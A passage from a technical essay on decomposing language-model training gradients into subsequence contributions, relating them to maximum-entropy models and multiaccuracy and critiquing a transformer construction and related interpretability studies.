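Since a gap lies between −1 and +1, the absolute value of a coefficient can't exceed the subsequence's frequency. For example, if a subsequence appears in one of every million contexts, its coefficient for any next token is at most 0.000001 in absolute value, however wrong the model is.

A small coefficient can therefore come from a rare subsequence or from a small gap. A value of 0.001 could belong to a subsequence that occurs in half of all contexts and has a gap of 0.002, or to one that occurs in a thousandth of them and has a gap of 1. The model is nearly right on average in the first case and as wrong as possible in the second. Dividing the coefficient by the subsequence's frequency gives the gap, which is needed to judge the predictions.

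A longer subsequence is never more frequent than one it contains, because every context with (Latin, singer, El) also contains (singer, El). The upper limit on the coefficient therefore falls or stays the same as we add tokens. The coefficient itself doesn't have to fall, since the longer subsequence may have a much larger gap.

A coefficient measures the model's remaining error, not the strength of an association. If a model has learned perfectly that "vis" follows (Latin, El), the gap for that pair is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the gradient. Ranking subsequences by their contributions at the end of training would therefore not show which ones the model relies on, and could even put the best-learned ones last.

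### What a zero means

Suppose that training starts with (singer, El) as the only feature. The model can't distinguish the two contexts, so it has to make the same prediction in both, and the loss is lowest when it gives "ton" a probability of 0.8. If (Latin, El) now becomes available, the coefficients for "ton" are

$$1.0\times(0.8-0.8)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times(0.8-0)=+0.16.$$

The common subsequence looks learned, while the model is badly wrong about the rare one. (Training with both features from the start never passes through this state, because the first step already separates the two contexts.)

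The gap for (singer, El) is zero because the model's errors cancel. Its error for "ton" is −0.2 in each of the eight plain contexts and +0.8 in each of the two Latin ones, or −1.6 and +1.6 in total. If we group the gradient by full context instead of by subsequence, the two coefficients are −0.16 and +0.16, so the errors no longer cancel. The zero gap is an average over the ten contexts, and the error is not zero in any of them.

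A step of size 1 from this state lowers the probability of "ton" in the Latin context from 0.80 to 0.74. This reduces the average over all ten contexts to about 0.79 and gives (singer, El) a gap of −0.01. That subsequence seemed to need no further change, but it has to change again because another one in the same contexts is still changing.

The example also shows that the more frequent of two subsequences reliably makes the larger contribution only when their gaps are similar. At the uniform start, the coefficient of (singer, El) was three times that of (Latin, El), but with predictions of 0.8 everywhere, the rarer (Latin, El) accounts for the entire gradient.

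Nonzero contributions can also cancel within a prompt. For example, a model might give "ton" a probability of 0.7 after "singer El" and 0.6 after "Latin singer El". The average over the ten contexts is 0.68, so the coefficient is −0.12 for (singer, El) and +0.12 for (Latin, El). These cancel, so the next step doesn't change the logits for the Latin prompt, even though the model still gives the wrong token the highest probability there.

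A contribution of zero may mean only that the subsequence is absent from the batch of text used to compute the gradient. A subsequence that occurs in one of every 100,000 contexts is missing from about 99 percent of batches of 1,000 tasks. When it does occur in a batch, its frequency there is at least 0.001, a hundred times its overall frequency. So a rare subsequence makes occasional large contributions, which look small only when averaged over many batches.

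### Maximum-entropy language models

In the 1990s, researchers trained language models using the same differences between counts. In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996) built a model from features, functions that equal 1 when a context and an output match a given pattern and 0 otherwise. Their introductory example was a translator's choice among five French renderings of the English word "in". For each feature, they required the model's expected count to equal the count observed in the training sample.

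Infinitely many models usually meet all of these requirements. Berger and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose probabilities are as uniform as the requirements allow. It has the form

$$\hat p(y\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(s,y)\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where $f_i$ is a feature, $\lambda_i$ is its trainable weight, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also show that, among all models of this form, it gives the training sample the highest likelihood. Choosing the most uniform model that matches the counts is therefore the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

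To connect this to subsequences, let the feature $f_{q,y}$ equal 1 when the context contains $q$ and the next token is $y$. The derivative of the loss with respect to its weight is the expected count minus the observed count, per training task:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\lambda_{q,y}}=P(q)\,\operatorname*{average}_{s\text{ contains }q}\hat p(y\mid s)\;-\;P(q)\,\operatorname*{share}_{s\text{ contains }q}(y^*=y)=P(q)\,g(q,y)$$

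This is the coefficient from the decomposition with weight 1. The toy model is a maximum-entropy model, with $u_y^\top W\varphi(q)$ as the weight of each feature. In a transformer, the correspondence holds for the coefficients but not for the parameters, because a single matrix must store far more associations than it has independent directions.

In *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, Rosenfeld (1996) used features that are subsequences in the sense used here. His "trigger pairs" link a word anywhere earlier in the document to the next word, so that "loan", for example, changes the probability of "bank". He combined them with features for adjacent words and trained the model on the *Wall Street Journal*. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 32 to 39 percent lower than the baseline's.

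Two estimates of the same probability can conflict in such a model. For example, a count over histories ending in "the" gives one probability for "bank", and a count over histories containing "loan" gives another. An older method averages the two. The maximum-entropy method requires each estimate to hold only on average over its own histories, which Rosenfeld notes is a much weaker condition than requiring it to hold in every history. This lets the model take account of other words in the history, but it also permits the state in which "ton" has a probability of 0.8 everywhere.

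Write $p_1$ for the probability of "ton" after "singer El" and $p_2$ for its probability after "Latin singer El". The gap for (singer, El) is zero whenever $0.8\,p_1+0.2\,p_2=0.8$, and the following three models all meet this condition:

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Gap for (singer, El) | Gap for (Latin, El) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The model in the last row gives the wrong answer probability 1 for the Latin prompt. If (singer, El) is the only feature, the maximum-entropy method selects the middle row, which is the most uniform. Adding (Latin, El) leaves only the first row. But a softmax with finite weights can't produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so training approaches this solution without reaching it. Berger and colleagues use a footnote to mention such cases, in which the maximum-entropy model is a limit of models with finite weights.

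When the coefficients are zero, a maximum-entropy model has the lowest loss possible with its features. The loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse solution. The same is true of a transformer's final linear map if the feature vectors stay fixed, but not of the full network, because training also changes the feature vectors. Even a maximum-entropy model with the lowest possible loss can make a wrong prediction, as in the middle row, if its features don't distinguish the contexts that matter.

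Rosenfeld also had to choose between rare but strong patterns and common but weak ones. "Brest" is much more informative about "Litovsk" than "stock" is about "bond", but "stock" occurs far more often. He ranked candidate pairs by average mutual information, which takes frequency into account, and concluded that most of the potential lay with high-frequency words. This ranking measures how useful a pair would be for reducing the average loss, so a pair like "Brest-Litovsk" can rank low even though an error there would matter to anyone asking about that city.

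Rosenfeld's data also show that a single average per subsequence can hide how predictions vary with distance and number of occurrences. In a one-million-word corpus, he and his colleagues tested how well one word predicts another at a fixed distance. Training-set perplexity was 83 for adjacent words, 119 at distance two and 139 at distance five, compared with 141 for a control at distance 1,000. Most of the information in such pairs is therefore at short distances, but a subsequence such as (singer, El) pools all distances. Rosenfeld also plotted how the probability of "shares" varied with the distance from the last "stock", and how that of "winter" varied with the number of earlier occurrences of "summer". He concluded that word pairs behave differently and need different levels of detail. A zero gap for (stock) and "shares" could still combine overestimates at long distances with underestimates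 at short ones.

One of his modifications would prevent the cancellation in the toy example. He excluded from each two-word feature the cases that a three-word feature already covered, so the features no longer overlapped, and training converged faster. If (singer, El) similarly excluded the two Latin contexts, its frequency would be 0.8 and its gap at 0.8 everywhere would be −0.2, so its coefficient would be −0.16 instead of zero. This is easy with sequences of adjacent words because they nest inside one another. Subsequences often overlap without either containing the other, so separating them fully would require a feature for every combination, which is nearly the same as using full contexts.

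The gap compares the model's predictions with the training data, which may differ from the true probabilities. After a subsequence that occurs twice, the observed share of any next token can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a model that generalises well may have to keep a gap for rare subsequences. Rosenfeld used a correction called Good–Turing discounting, which sets targets that differ from the observed counts.

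### Multiaccuracy

Research on algorithmic fairness has studied the requirement that gaps be zero for many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers predictors that estimate a probability for each person, such as that of repaying a loan. A predictor is called accurate in expectation for a group if its average prediction is within a small tolerance of the group's average true probability. For a language model, contexts take the place of people, a group is all contexts that contain a given subsequence, and the event that $y$ comes next takes the place of repayment. The difference between the two averages is then the probability gap, except that the paper uses true probabilities where the gap uses observed outcomes.

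A predictor that meets this condition for every group in a chosen family is, in later terminology, multiaccurate. The definition in Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, is

$$\operatorname{average}\big[c(x)\,\big(f(x)-y(x)\big)\big]\le\alpha\quad\text{for every test } c \text{ in the family}$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $y(x)$ is the outcome, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Let one test equal 1 for contexts that contain $q$ and 0 for the rest, and let another be its negative. Together, the two require $P(q)\,|g(q,y)|\le\alpha$. This is a limit on frequency times gap, and with constant weights of 1 it is a limit on the coefficient in the gradient.

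The two definitions treat rare groups differently when the tolerance is not zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the gap, but their learning algorithm requires every group to make up a minimum share of the population. Kim and colleagues limit the product of the gap and the group's share, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.1 for a subsequence that appears in a tenth of all contexts, and any gap for one that appears in fewer than a hundredth. Similarly, the gradient can be small even when the gap for a rare subsequence is large.

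Kim and colleagues also prove that if a model is multiaccurate with tolerance $\alpha$, its error rate on any group that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population is at most $2(\alpha+\tau)/\gamma$, where $\tau$ measures how far the best test in the family is from matching the correct labels on that group. The test for (Latin, El) matches them perfectly, since "ton" never follows, so the error rate in the two Latin contexts is at most $2\alpha/0.2=10\alpha$. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is at most 10 percent. If the model predicts 0.8 everywhere, the smallest tolerance it meets is 0.16, which gives an uninformative bound of 160 percent, and the model is wrong in both Latin contexts. For a group that makes up a millionth of the population, the tolerance would have to be below 0.0000005 for the bound to fall below 100 percent.

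Multiaccuracy gives no such protection to a group outside the family unless some test in the family nearly matches that group's labels. With (singer, El) as the only group, all three models in the table above are perfectly multiaccurate. Calibration is stricter. It requires the event to occur in 80 percent of the cases where the model predicts 0.8, and likewise for every other predicted value. This rules out the model with 0.75 and 1, because "ton" always follows where it predicts 0.75 and never follows where it predicts 1. But it does not rule out the model that predicts 0.8 everywhere, since "ton" follows in eight of the ten cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same weakness in lending. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repayment, which is perfectly calibrated but unfair to the members who would repay.

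Their proposal, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a rich family. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) reports that a less demanding alternative, multiaccuracy combined with calibration over the whole population, recovers many of the same benefits. For the toy model, multiaccuracy is enough once the family includes (Latin, El).

The simplest algorithm from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues finds a group with a gap, shifts every prediction in the group by that amount, and repeats. Correcting one group can partly undo the correction of another. On the ten pairs, the algorithm starts with $(p_1,p_2)=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and corrects (singer, El) first, which gives (0.8, 0.8). Correcting (Latin, El) then gives (0.8, 0), but lowers the average over all ten contexts to 0.64. Correcting (singer, El) again gives (0.96, 0.16), which brings back part of the Latin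 error. The errors shrink by a factor of five in each round. In the worst case, the number of corrections needed grows as the smallest group's share shrinks. Gradient descent adjusts logits instead of probabilities and makes all its corrections at once.

Long texts have too many subsequences to check one by one. Kim and colleagues avoid individual checks by training a simple model, the auditor, to predict the errors of the model under test. In their experiments, the auditor was a ridge regression or a decision tree. If it finds no pattern, the predictions pass, but this only rules out biases that the auditor could learn. Small samples limit the check further. To relate true probabilities to observed outcomes with 95 percent confidence, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need a tolerance of about 0.04 for a group of 1,000 and about 0.87 for a group of two. A measured gap of zero over two contexts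 is therefore almost no evidence about the true gap.

### Recovering the contributions from the weights

The analysis so far assumes access to the training contexts and the model's predictions. The gradient matrix alone does not determine the coefficients when there are more subsequences than dimensions. The same is true of the weights that training builds up from such gradients.

In the toy model, let (singer, El) have the embedding (1, 0) and (Latin, El) the embedding (0, 1). The row for "ton" in the first gradient is then −0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (−0.3, 0.1). Now add a third subsequence, (folk, El), with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). It occurs in none of the ten contexts, so its true coefficient is zero. But the same row is also equal to

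$$-0.5\times(0.6,\,0.8)+0.5\times(0,\,1)$$

According to this second split, (singer, El) contributed nothing and (folk, El) had a large effect. The matrix fits both splits equally well.

The training data rule out the second split here, because (folk, El) has a frequency of zero and the coefficient of (Latin, El) can't exceed its frequency of 0.2.

The matrix is still ambiguous when the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, because the advantage of such embeddings is that far more of them fit than there are dimensions. With 16,000 subsequences in 768 dimensions, the coefficients for each next token can change in at least 15,232 independent ways without changing the matrix. An analyst can prefer the split with the fewest non-zero coefficients, which may often be a sensible guess, but that preference is an extra assumption.

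The subsequences (Latin, El) and (Latin, singer, El) occur in the same two contexts, so their frequencies, gaps and coefficients are identical throughout training. If the chosen set included both with weight 1, the first step would raise the logit of "ton" in the Latin context by 0.1 instead of 0.2, because two subsequences would be lowering it instead of one. Even with the data, we can't tell which of the two sets is right. The choice would matter for a new prompt such as "Latin dancer El", which contains only the shorter subsequence.

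## Can a transformer represent its input as a sum of subsequences?

The decomposition assumes that the vector at each position is a weighted sum of subsequence embeddings. Sun and colleagues justify this with Theorem 2.4 (A.4 in the appendix). They prove it by writing down suitable weights by hand, first for one pair of tokens, then for many pairs, and finally for longer subsequences.

### One pair of tokens

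To detect the pair (coffee, at), the construction uses two attention heads and one neuron in the first layer, where the vector at each position is simply the token's embedding. The first head has the key-query matrix

$$W_{KQ}=\gamma\,\varphi(\text{coffee})\,\varphi(\text{at})^\top$$

where $\gamma$ is a large number. If the current token is "at", an earlier "coffee" gets a score of $\gamma$ and all other tokens get scores near zero. Nearly all the attention then goes to "coffee", and the head outputs its embedding. If there is no "coffee", the head outputs an average of unrelated embeddings. The second head copies the embedding of the current token.

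The neuron takes the inner product of the first head's output with $\varphi(\text{coffee})$, adds the inner product of the second head's output with $\varphi(\text{at})$, and subtracts a threshold of 1. It outputs the result if positive, and 0 otherwise.

| Context | First head | Second head | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never drinks coffee at | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She never drinks tea at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
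| She never drinks coffee after | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the current token is wrong, so the first head spreads its attention evenly over five tokens and gives "coffee" a weight of only one fifth. The layer multiplies the neuron's output by a new vector, $\varphi(\text{coffee, at})$, and adds the product to the vector at the current position.

Sun and colleagues use the identity matrix as the second head's key-query matrix, which gives the current token a score of 1 and other tokens scores near 0. After softmax, the current token's attention weight is only 0.40 in a context of five different tokens and 0.003 in a context of a thousand, and the neuron's output shrinks with it. Multiplying the identity matrix by a large number fixes this.

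The second problem concerns pairs that repeat a token, such as (the, the). A head can attend to its own position, so the first head counts the current "the" as the earlier one. The neuron then outputs 1 even if the context contains "the" only once. Real transformers have information about token positions that could prevent this, but the construction doesn't use any.

### Many pairs

For a set of $N$ pairs, the first head's matrix becomes a sum of $N$ outer products, one per pair, and the layer has $N$ neurons. Pairs that end in the same token split the first head's attention, which is why (never, at) and (coffee, at) each got a weight of about one half in the earlier example. If the score for "coffee" were 2 higher, the weights would be 0.88 for (coffee, at) and 0.12 for (never, at).

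Repetition also changes the weights. If a context contains "coffee" twice and "never" once, with equal scores, softmax gives (coffee, at) a weight of two thirds. Sun and colleagues' printed formula for this weight multiplies the score by the number of occurrences, but it should multiply the exponential of the score. If both scores were 10, the printed formula would give (coffee, at) a weight of more than 99.99 percent.

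### Longer subsequences

The proof builds longer subsequences by joining halves. For (never, drinks, coffee, at), the first layer marks (never, drinks) at the position of "drinks" and (coffee, at) at the position of "at". In the second layer, one head at "at" finds the position that holds the left half, the other head copies the vector that holds the right half, and a neuron checks that both are present. Each layer can double the length, so a subsequence of eight tokens takes three layers and one of 1,024 tokens takes ten.

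This procedure can detect subsequences that aren't there. For example, the context "the coffee she never drinks at" contains (never, drinks), which ends at "drinks", and (coffee, at), which ends at "at". The second layer then detects (never, drinks, coffee, at), although "coffee" comes before "never". This happens because the construction checks only that the left half ends before the right half ends, when it should check that the left half ends before the right half begins. Adding a single token per layer would fix this, since a right part of one token begins and ends at the same position, but eight tokens would then take seven layers instead of three. Using information about positions might fix the error while keeping the depth logarithmic.

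There is also no fixed threshold that can always distinguish having both halves from having only one, although Sun and colleagues say only that a suitable value will work. If competition has reduced the weights of both halves to 0.5, their sum is 1. The sum is also 1 when the right half is present with weight 1 and the left half is missing.

A second neuron per subsequence would solve this. Write $x$ for the sum after subtracting the threshold of 1, and $\delta$ for the smallest value of $x$ that should count as a detection. The two neurons together compute

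$$\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x}{\delta}\right)-\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x}{\delta}-1\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 whenever $x$ is at least $\delta$, and 0 whenever $x$ is zero or negative. If every layer does this, each detected subsequence passes on a weight of 1, and the next layer can use the same threshold. (The interference between embeddings has to stay well below $\delta$.) The repair would also make $\mu_q$ constant, as the formula with frequency and gap requires, though the attention weights in the last layer would still vary.

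### How large the network would have to be

Write $N$ for the number of chosen subsequences, $m$ for the length of the longest, $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest inner product allowed between two different embeddings. The theorem gives these sizes, each up to a constant factor:

| Quantity | Stated size |
|---|---|
| Layers | $\log_2 m$ |
| Neurons per layer | $N m$ |
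| Dimensions of the vectors | $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln\big(\varepsilon\,(V+Nm)\big)$ |

Representing $N$ pairs takes exactly $N$ neurons, so a million pairs need a million neurons in a single layer. Each neuron has three weights per dimension, two incoming and one outgoing. With 4,096 dimensions, the layer has about 12 billion weights, more than the roughly 7 billion parameters in all of Olmo-7B. A million subsequences of eight tokens could need 4 million neurons for the pairs, 2 million for the groups of four and 1 million for the full subsequences, unless many of the subsequences share parts.

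The number of dimensions grows much more slowly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a million subsequences of up to eight tokens, the formula gives about 1,360. A billion subsequences would raise this to only about 2,050. (The appendix derives the formula from an upper limit on how many near-orthogonal vectors fit, whereas the theorem needs a guarantee that they fit. A standard covering argument provides that guarantee with nearly the same numbers.)

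However, the formula considers the embeddings only two at a time, and the first head's matrix adds up many outer products. Suppose the vectors have 2,500 dimensions and random directions, and 10,000 of the chosen pairs end in "at". When the current token is "at", a token that belongs to none of these pairs should get a score of zero, but it gets 10,000 errors of about $0.02\gamma$ each, with random signs. These typically add up to about $2\gamma$, twice the score that a token in one of the pairs should get. To keep the total error well below $\gamma$, the model would need a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of pairs that share a last token, rather than to its logarithm. Trained weights may well be more efficient than a plain sum of outer products, and several heads could divide the pairs among themselves.

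With these repairs, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist for a finite set of subsequences chosen in advance. It does not show that gradient descent finds such weights, or that a trained model uses subsequences as its features. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that transformers "effectively function as" subsequence embedding models. A proof by construction can't establish that, since one could also write down weights that detect other kinds of features.

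### Competition for attention

Sun and colleagues also say that near-orthogonal embeddings make the associations act independently. But the weights of the embeddings still depend on one another, because the subsequences compete for attention. This complicates even the simplest case, the transformers with a single attention layer that Elhage and colleagues described through tables of skip-trigrams. (A footnote in their paper acknowledges that the attention to one token depends on all the others.)

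A small prediction task shows the difference between such a transformer and a table of independent skip-trigrams. All four contexts are equally common:

| Context | Next token |
|---|---|
| always sleeps so | rested |
| always wakes so | tired |
| never sleeps so | tired |
| never wakes so | rested |

In a table of independent skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds a fixed amount to the logit of "rested" minus the logit of "tired". To get all four contexts right, the amounts must have a positive sum for "always" and "sleeps" and for "never" and "wakes", but a negative sum for "always" and "wakes" and for "never" and "sleeps". This is impossible, because adding the two positive sums gives the total of all four amounts, and so does adding the two negative sums. If "so" also adds a fixed amount, it can be included in the amounts for "always" and "never", and the argument still holds.

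One attention layer with two heads can solve the task. At "so", the first head gives "never" a score of 10, "sleeps" and "wakes" a score of 5, and the other words a score of 0. It raises "rested" when it attends to "sleeps" and "tired" when it attends to "wakes", and has no effect when it attends to "never". The first head therefore determines the prediction in the two contexts with "always" and has almost no effect in the two with "never". The second head attends mostly to "always" when that word is present, which has no effect on the prediction. In the contexts with "never", it raises "tired" when it attends to "sleeps" and "rested" when it attends to "wakes".

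In the first head, the pair (sleeps, so) has a weight of 0.987 after "always" and 0.007 after "never". The assumption of constant weights fails badly here, and this matters for the gradient. Suppose the head already has these attention scores, but the model still gives both answers a probability of 0.5. Every pair then has a probability gap of zero, because each answer follows it half the time. According to the formula with constant weights, the output-value matrix should get no gradient at all. The actual coefficient for (sleeps, so) and "rested" is

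$$\frac{0.987\times(-0.5)+0.007\times(+0.5)}{4}\approx-0.12$$

which raises the logit of "rested", as it should. The entire coefficient comes from the covariance between the weight and the prediction error.

Adding three-token subsequences such as (never, sleeps, so) to the chosen set would also solve the task, with constant weights. A large enough set can represent any function of the context, since every context is a subsequence of itself. But the longer the subsequences are, the less a model can share between contexts.

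How much the competition matters depends on the text. If "never" and "sleeps" rarely precede the same "so", they rarely compete, and the weight of each may be nearly constant. The two attention matrices don't contain information about how often this happens. A list of skip-trigrams can therefore correctly describe which associations a head has stored, but predicting the head's output also requires knowing which of them occur together.

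### N-gram rules and trained models

There is some evidence, mostly from small models, that trained models depend on parts of their contexts in roughly the way the theorem suggests. Before Sun and colleagues' paper appeared, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared the predictions of a 160-million-parameter transformer with counts from its training data. The data were TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-4.

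Nguyen defined a family of rules that each take the most recent tokens and keep, drop or replace each one with a wildcard. For the context "never drinks coffee at", one rule keeps "never" and "at", drops "drinks", and replaces "coffee" with a wildcard. It then finds every three-token stretch of the training text that begins with "never" and ends with "at", and counts which tokens come next. With up to six tokens of context, there are 233 different rules.

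For each context, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's most likely token was also the model's first choice in 79 percent of cases on TinyStories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. This measure is generous because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will fit by chance. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the predictions rather than an explanation, which would require specifying in advance which rule applies.

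The rules also differ from subsequences in Sun and colleagues' sense. A wildcard stands for exactly one token, and when a rule drops a token, the remaining ones must appear next to each other in the matching text. The subsequence (never, at), by contrast, matches any text where "at" comes anywhere after "never". The 79 percent result therefore supports the idea that parts of the context often suffice, but it was not measured using features with arbitrary gaps.

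A further experiment by Nguyen suggests that the fit is not just chance. He trained five models on the same data in different orders and compared their predictions on about 6,000 contexts of seven tokens. When the models agreed, a rule based on the most recent tokens usually fit well, even if the full context was rare in the training data. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions were close to what the full context would imply and others had almost nothing in common with it, which would not happen if the models had simply memorised whole contexts.

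### Heads that respond to n-grams and skip n-grams

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examines the heads of a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The paper uses "multigram" to mean a frequent subsequence together with its next token. Most of its multigrams have only three or four tokens, and many have no gaps.

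Wang and colleagues classified six of the eight heads in the second layer as multigram heads. The category consists of the heads left after they had identified induction heads and heads that attend to the current or previous token. The name is still partly justified, because disabling these remaining heads tended to harm the prediction of multigrams in particular.

One head in the second layer specialises in closing brackets, and it provides evidence that patterns can build on one another across layers. Wang and colleagues tested it on artificial sentences with parentheses, some of which had quotation marks nested inside. Replacing the head's output with its average sharply increased the loss on closing brackets. They then replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only where those outputs fed into the bracket head. Late in training, this increased the loss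 for nested brackets and had little effect on simple ones. So the second layer uses the results of the first to recognise a more complex pattern, as in Sun and colleagues' construction. The mechanism must be different, though, because this model has no neurons to check that two halves are present.

The two other heads in the second layer are harder to describe with a list of subsequences. They are induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A appears again, the head predicts B. This one rule applies to any two tokens. A list of subsequences could describe the same behaviour, but it would need a separate entry (A, B, A) for every pair, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

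### Helpful and harmful weights

A model's weights can also contain associations that its training data never supported. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a second network to translate the model's feed-forward layer into 4,096 more interpretable features, then calculated the direct connection between every pair of units (tokens, positions, these features and the possible next tokens). The paper calls these roughly 331 million connections virtual weights.

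The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They arise because the model has to fit the embeddings of 4,096 tokens, along with everything else, into 256 dimensions.

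In the decomposition, the probability gap for "IN" and "utions" can never be negative, because the observed frequency is zero. On this direct path, the pair's own contribution to the gradient could therefore only lower the logit of "utions". The large positive connection must have come from other associations that use the same dimensions, or from the random values at the start of training. The correction stays weak because other parts of the model already make "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so the gap is tiny. A strong association in a model's weights therefore does not prove that the subsequence and next token occurred together in the training data.

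Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness is the average increase in loss after removing it. Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but a connection's size was a much less reliable guide to helpfulness.

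Connections can also cancel one another. One feature in the model is active mainly at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. These inputs have almost no net effect because position signals arriving through attention offset them nearly exactly. Reading the connections one by one would therefore give the wrong idea of what activates the feature.

Many useful connections remained after filtering. Of 7,765 randomly sampled connections, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of all connections would account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that a different choice of units would allow a sparser description. Their experiment did not test subsequences as units, so it does not show whether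 those would allow one.

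## What can be separated exactly in the gradients of a real transformer?

Backpropagation computes the training gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers and adding up many products. Grouping these products in different ways splits the gradient by position in the text, by pair of positions, or by the route an error takes through the network. These splits are exact for real models and need no assumption about what the model's vectors represent. None of them splits the gradient by subsequence, although the split by pairs comes close in the first layer.

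### By position

A linear layer multiplies the vector $x_i$ at every position by the same matrix $W$. Write $\delta_i$ for the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output at position $i$. For one text of $n$ tokens,

$$\nabla_W\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,x_i^\top$$

This holds for any linear layer at any depth. Non-linear steps and normalisation layers elsewhere in the network affect the values of $\delta_i$ and $x_i$, but not the form of the sum.

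Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, used this formula to interpret the gradients of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. They took 100 prompts about facts, assigned each a new answer, and computed one gradient per prompt from the error in the final prediction. A sum of $n$ outer products has rank at most $n$. The gradient of each layer's first feed-forward matrix reached this limit, with rank equal to the prompt length, more than 98.5 percent of the time. The exception was the last layer, where the gradient had rank 1 because only the final position in that layer can affect the final prediction. In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction at every position, so the last layer has an error vector at every position.

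If we ignore normalisation, the error vector at the final position starts out as a sum of output embeddings, each multiplied by its prediction error. For the coffee example, it is

$$0.665\,u_{\text{home}}-0.755\,u_{\text{night}}+0.090\,u_{\text{work}}$$

Katz and colleagues describe this vector as dominated by the target token. This description is most accurate when the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens. Here "home" has almost as large a coefficient as "night". Similarly, when they edited a model to continue "Pikachu is a type of" with "music", the error vector at the last position mainly represented "Pokémon" and "music", with opposite signs.

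They read such vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the output matrix to see which tokens it favours. In a medium-sized GPT-2, they changed the answer to "Lionel Messi plays for" from "Barcelona" to "Paris". At layer 14, the error vectors for "Messi" and "for" had a length of 0.165, while those for the other tokens were between 0.026 and 0.067. The error vector for "for" pointed strongly away from "Paris", so a gradient step would add "Paris" to the layer's output. In a larger GPT-2, the error vectors were largest for the subject's tokens in the first layers and for the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

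Katz and colleagues also tested this interpretation by editing a model without backpropagation. They took the outer product of the target's output embedding and the last position's input vector, and added a multiple of it to one feed-forward matrix. Across 1,000 facts, this changed the model's answers about as reliably as the leading editing methods of the time, but it generalised less well to paraphrases than one of those methods, ROME. The outer product clearly has the expected effect on the prompt it came from, but it isn't necessarily a general association between a phrase and an answer.

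Gradients are much harder to interpret without a split of this kind. In an early attempt, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how much each training text changed each parameter. The records for one model took up 882 gigabytes. The researchers found a neuron whose weights changed sharply for texts containing "war", and compared the model's top predictions with and without it. Of the cases where either prediction was "war", the two differed in 56 percent. The researchers had seen no sign of this in the neuron's activations. But the method worked poorly on neurons in earlier layers, and the researchers had to infer the relevant word by comparing word frequencies across the texts.

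### Why a position is not a token

Except at the very start of the network, the input vector $x_5$ contains information that attention has brought from earlier tokens, so the term for position 5 is not the contribution of the fifth token alone. In the Messi example, the logit lens decoded the input vector at "for" as "Team". The word "for" doesn't suggest a team, so this information must have come from the words before it.

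In "She never drinks coffee at", the split by position puts all 16 subsequences that end in "at" into one term, along with anything else the vector at "at" may represent. To separate them, we would need to know how that vector divides into parts, which the model-based derivation assumed.

The error vector also mixes tokens, but in the opposite direction. At "coffee", it includes the error in predicting "at" and, through attention, errors in later predictions. The term for "coffee" therefore depends on words both before and after it.

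For the first feed-forward layer, one more exact step is possible. With a single attention head, its input at position $t$ is the token's own embedding plus the attention output. If we hold the scale of any normalisation layer at its computed value, the term for position $t$ is proportional to

$$\delta_t\,x_t^\top+\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}\,\delta_t\,(W_{OV}\,x_i)^\top$$

where the $x_i$ are token embeddings. This separates the part that arrived from "coffee" from the part that arrived from "never", though the attention weights and the error vector still depend on the whole text. It doesn't continue to later layers, because the feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function to the mixture.

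### By pair of positions

The key-query matrix determines the attention score between two positions, so its gradient splits by pairs. Write $z_{ti}=x_i^\top W_{KQ}x_t$ for the score that position $t$ gives to position $i$ before the softmax. Then

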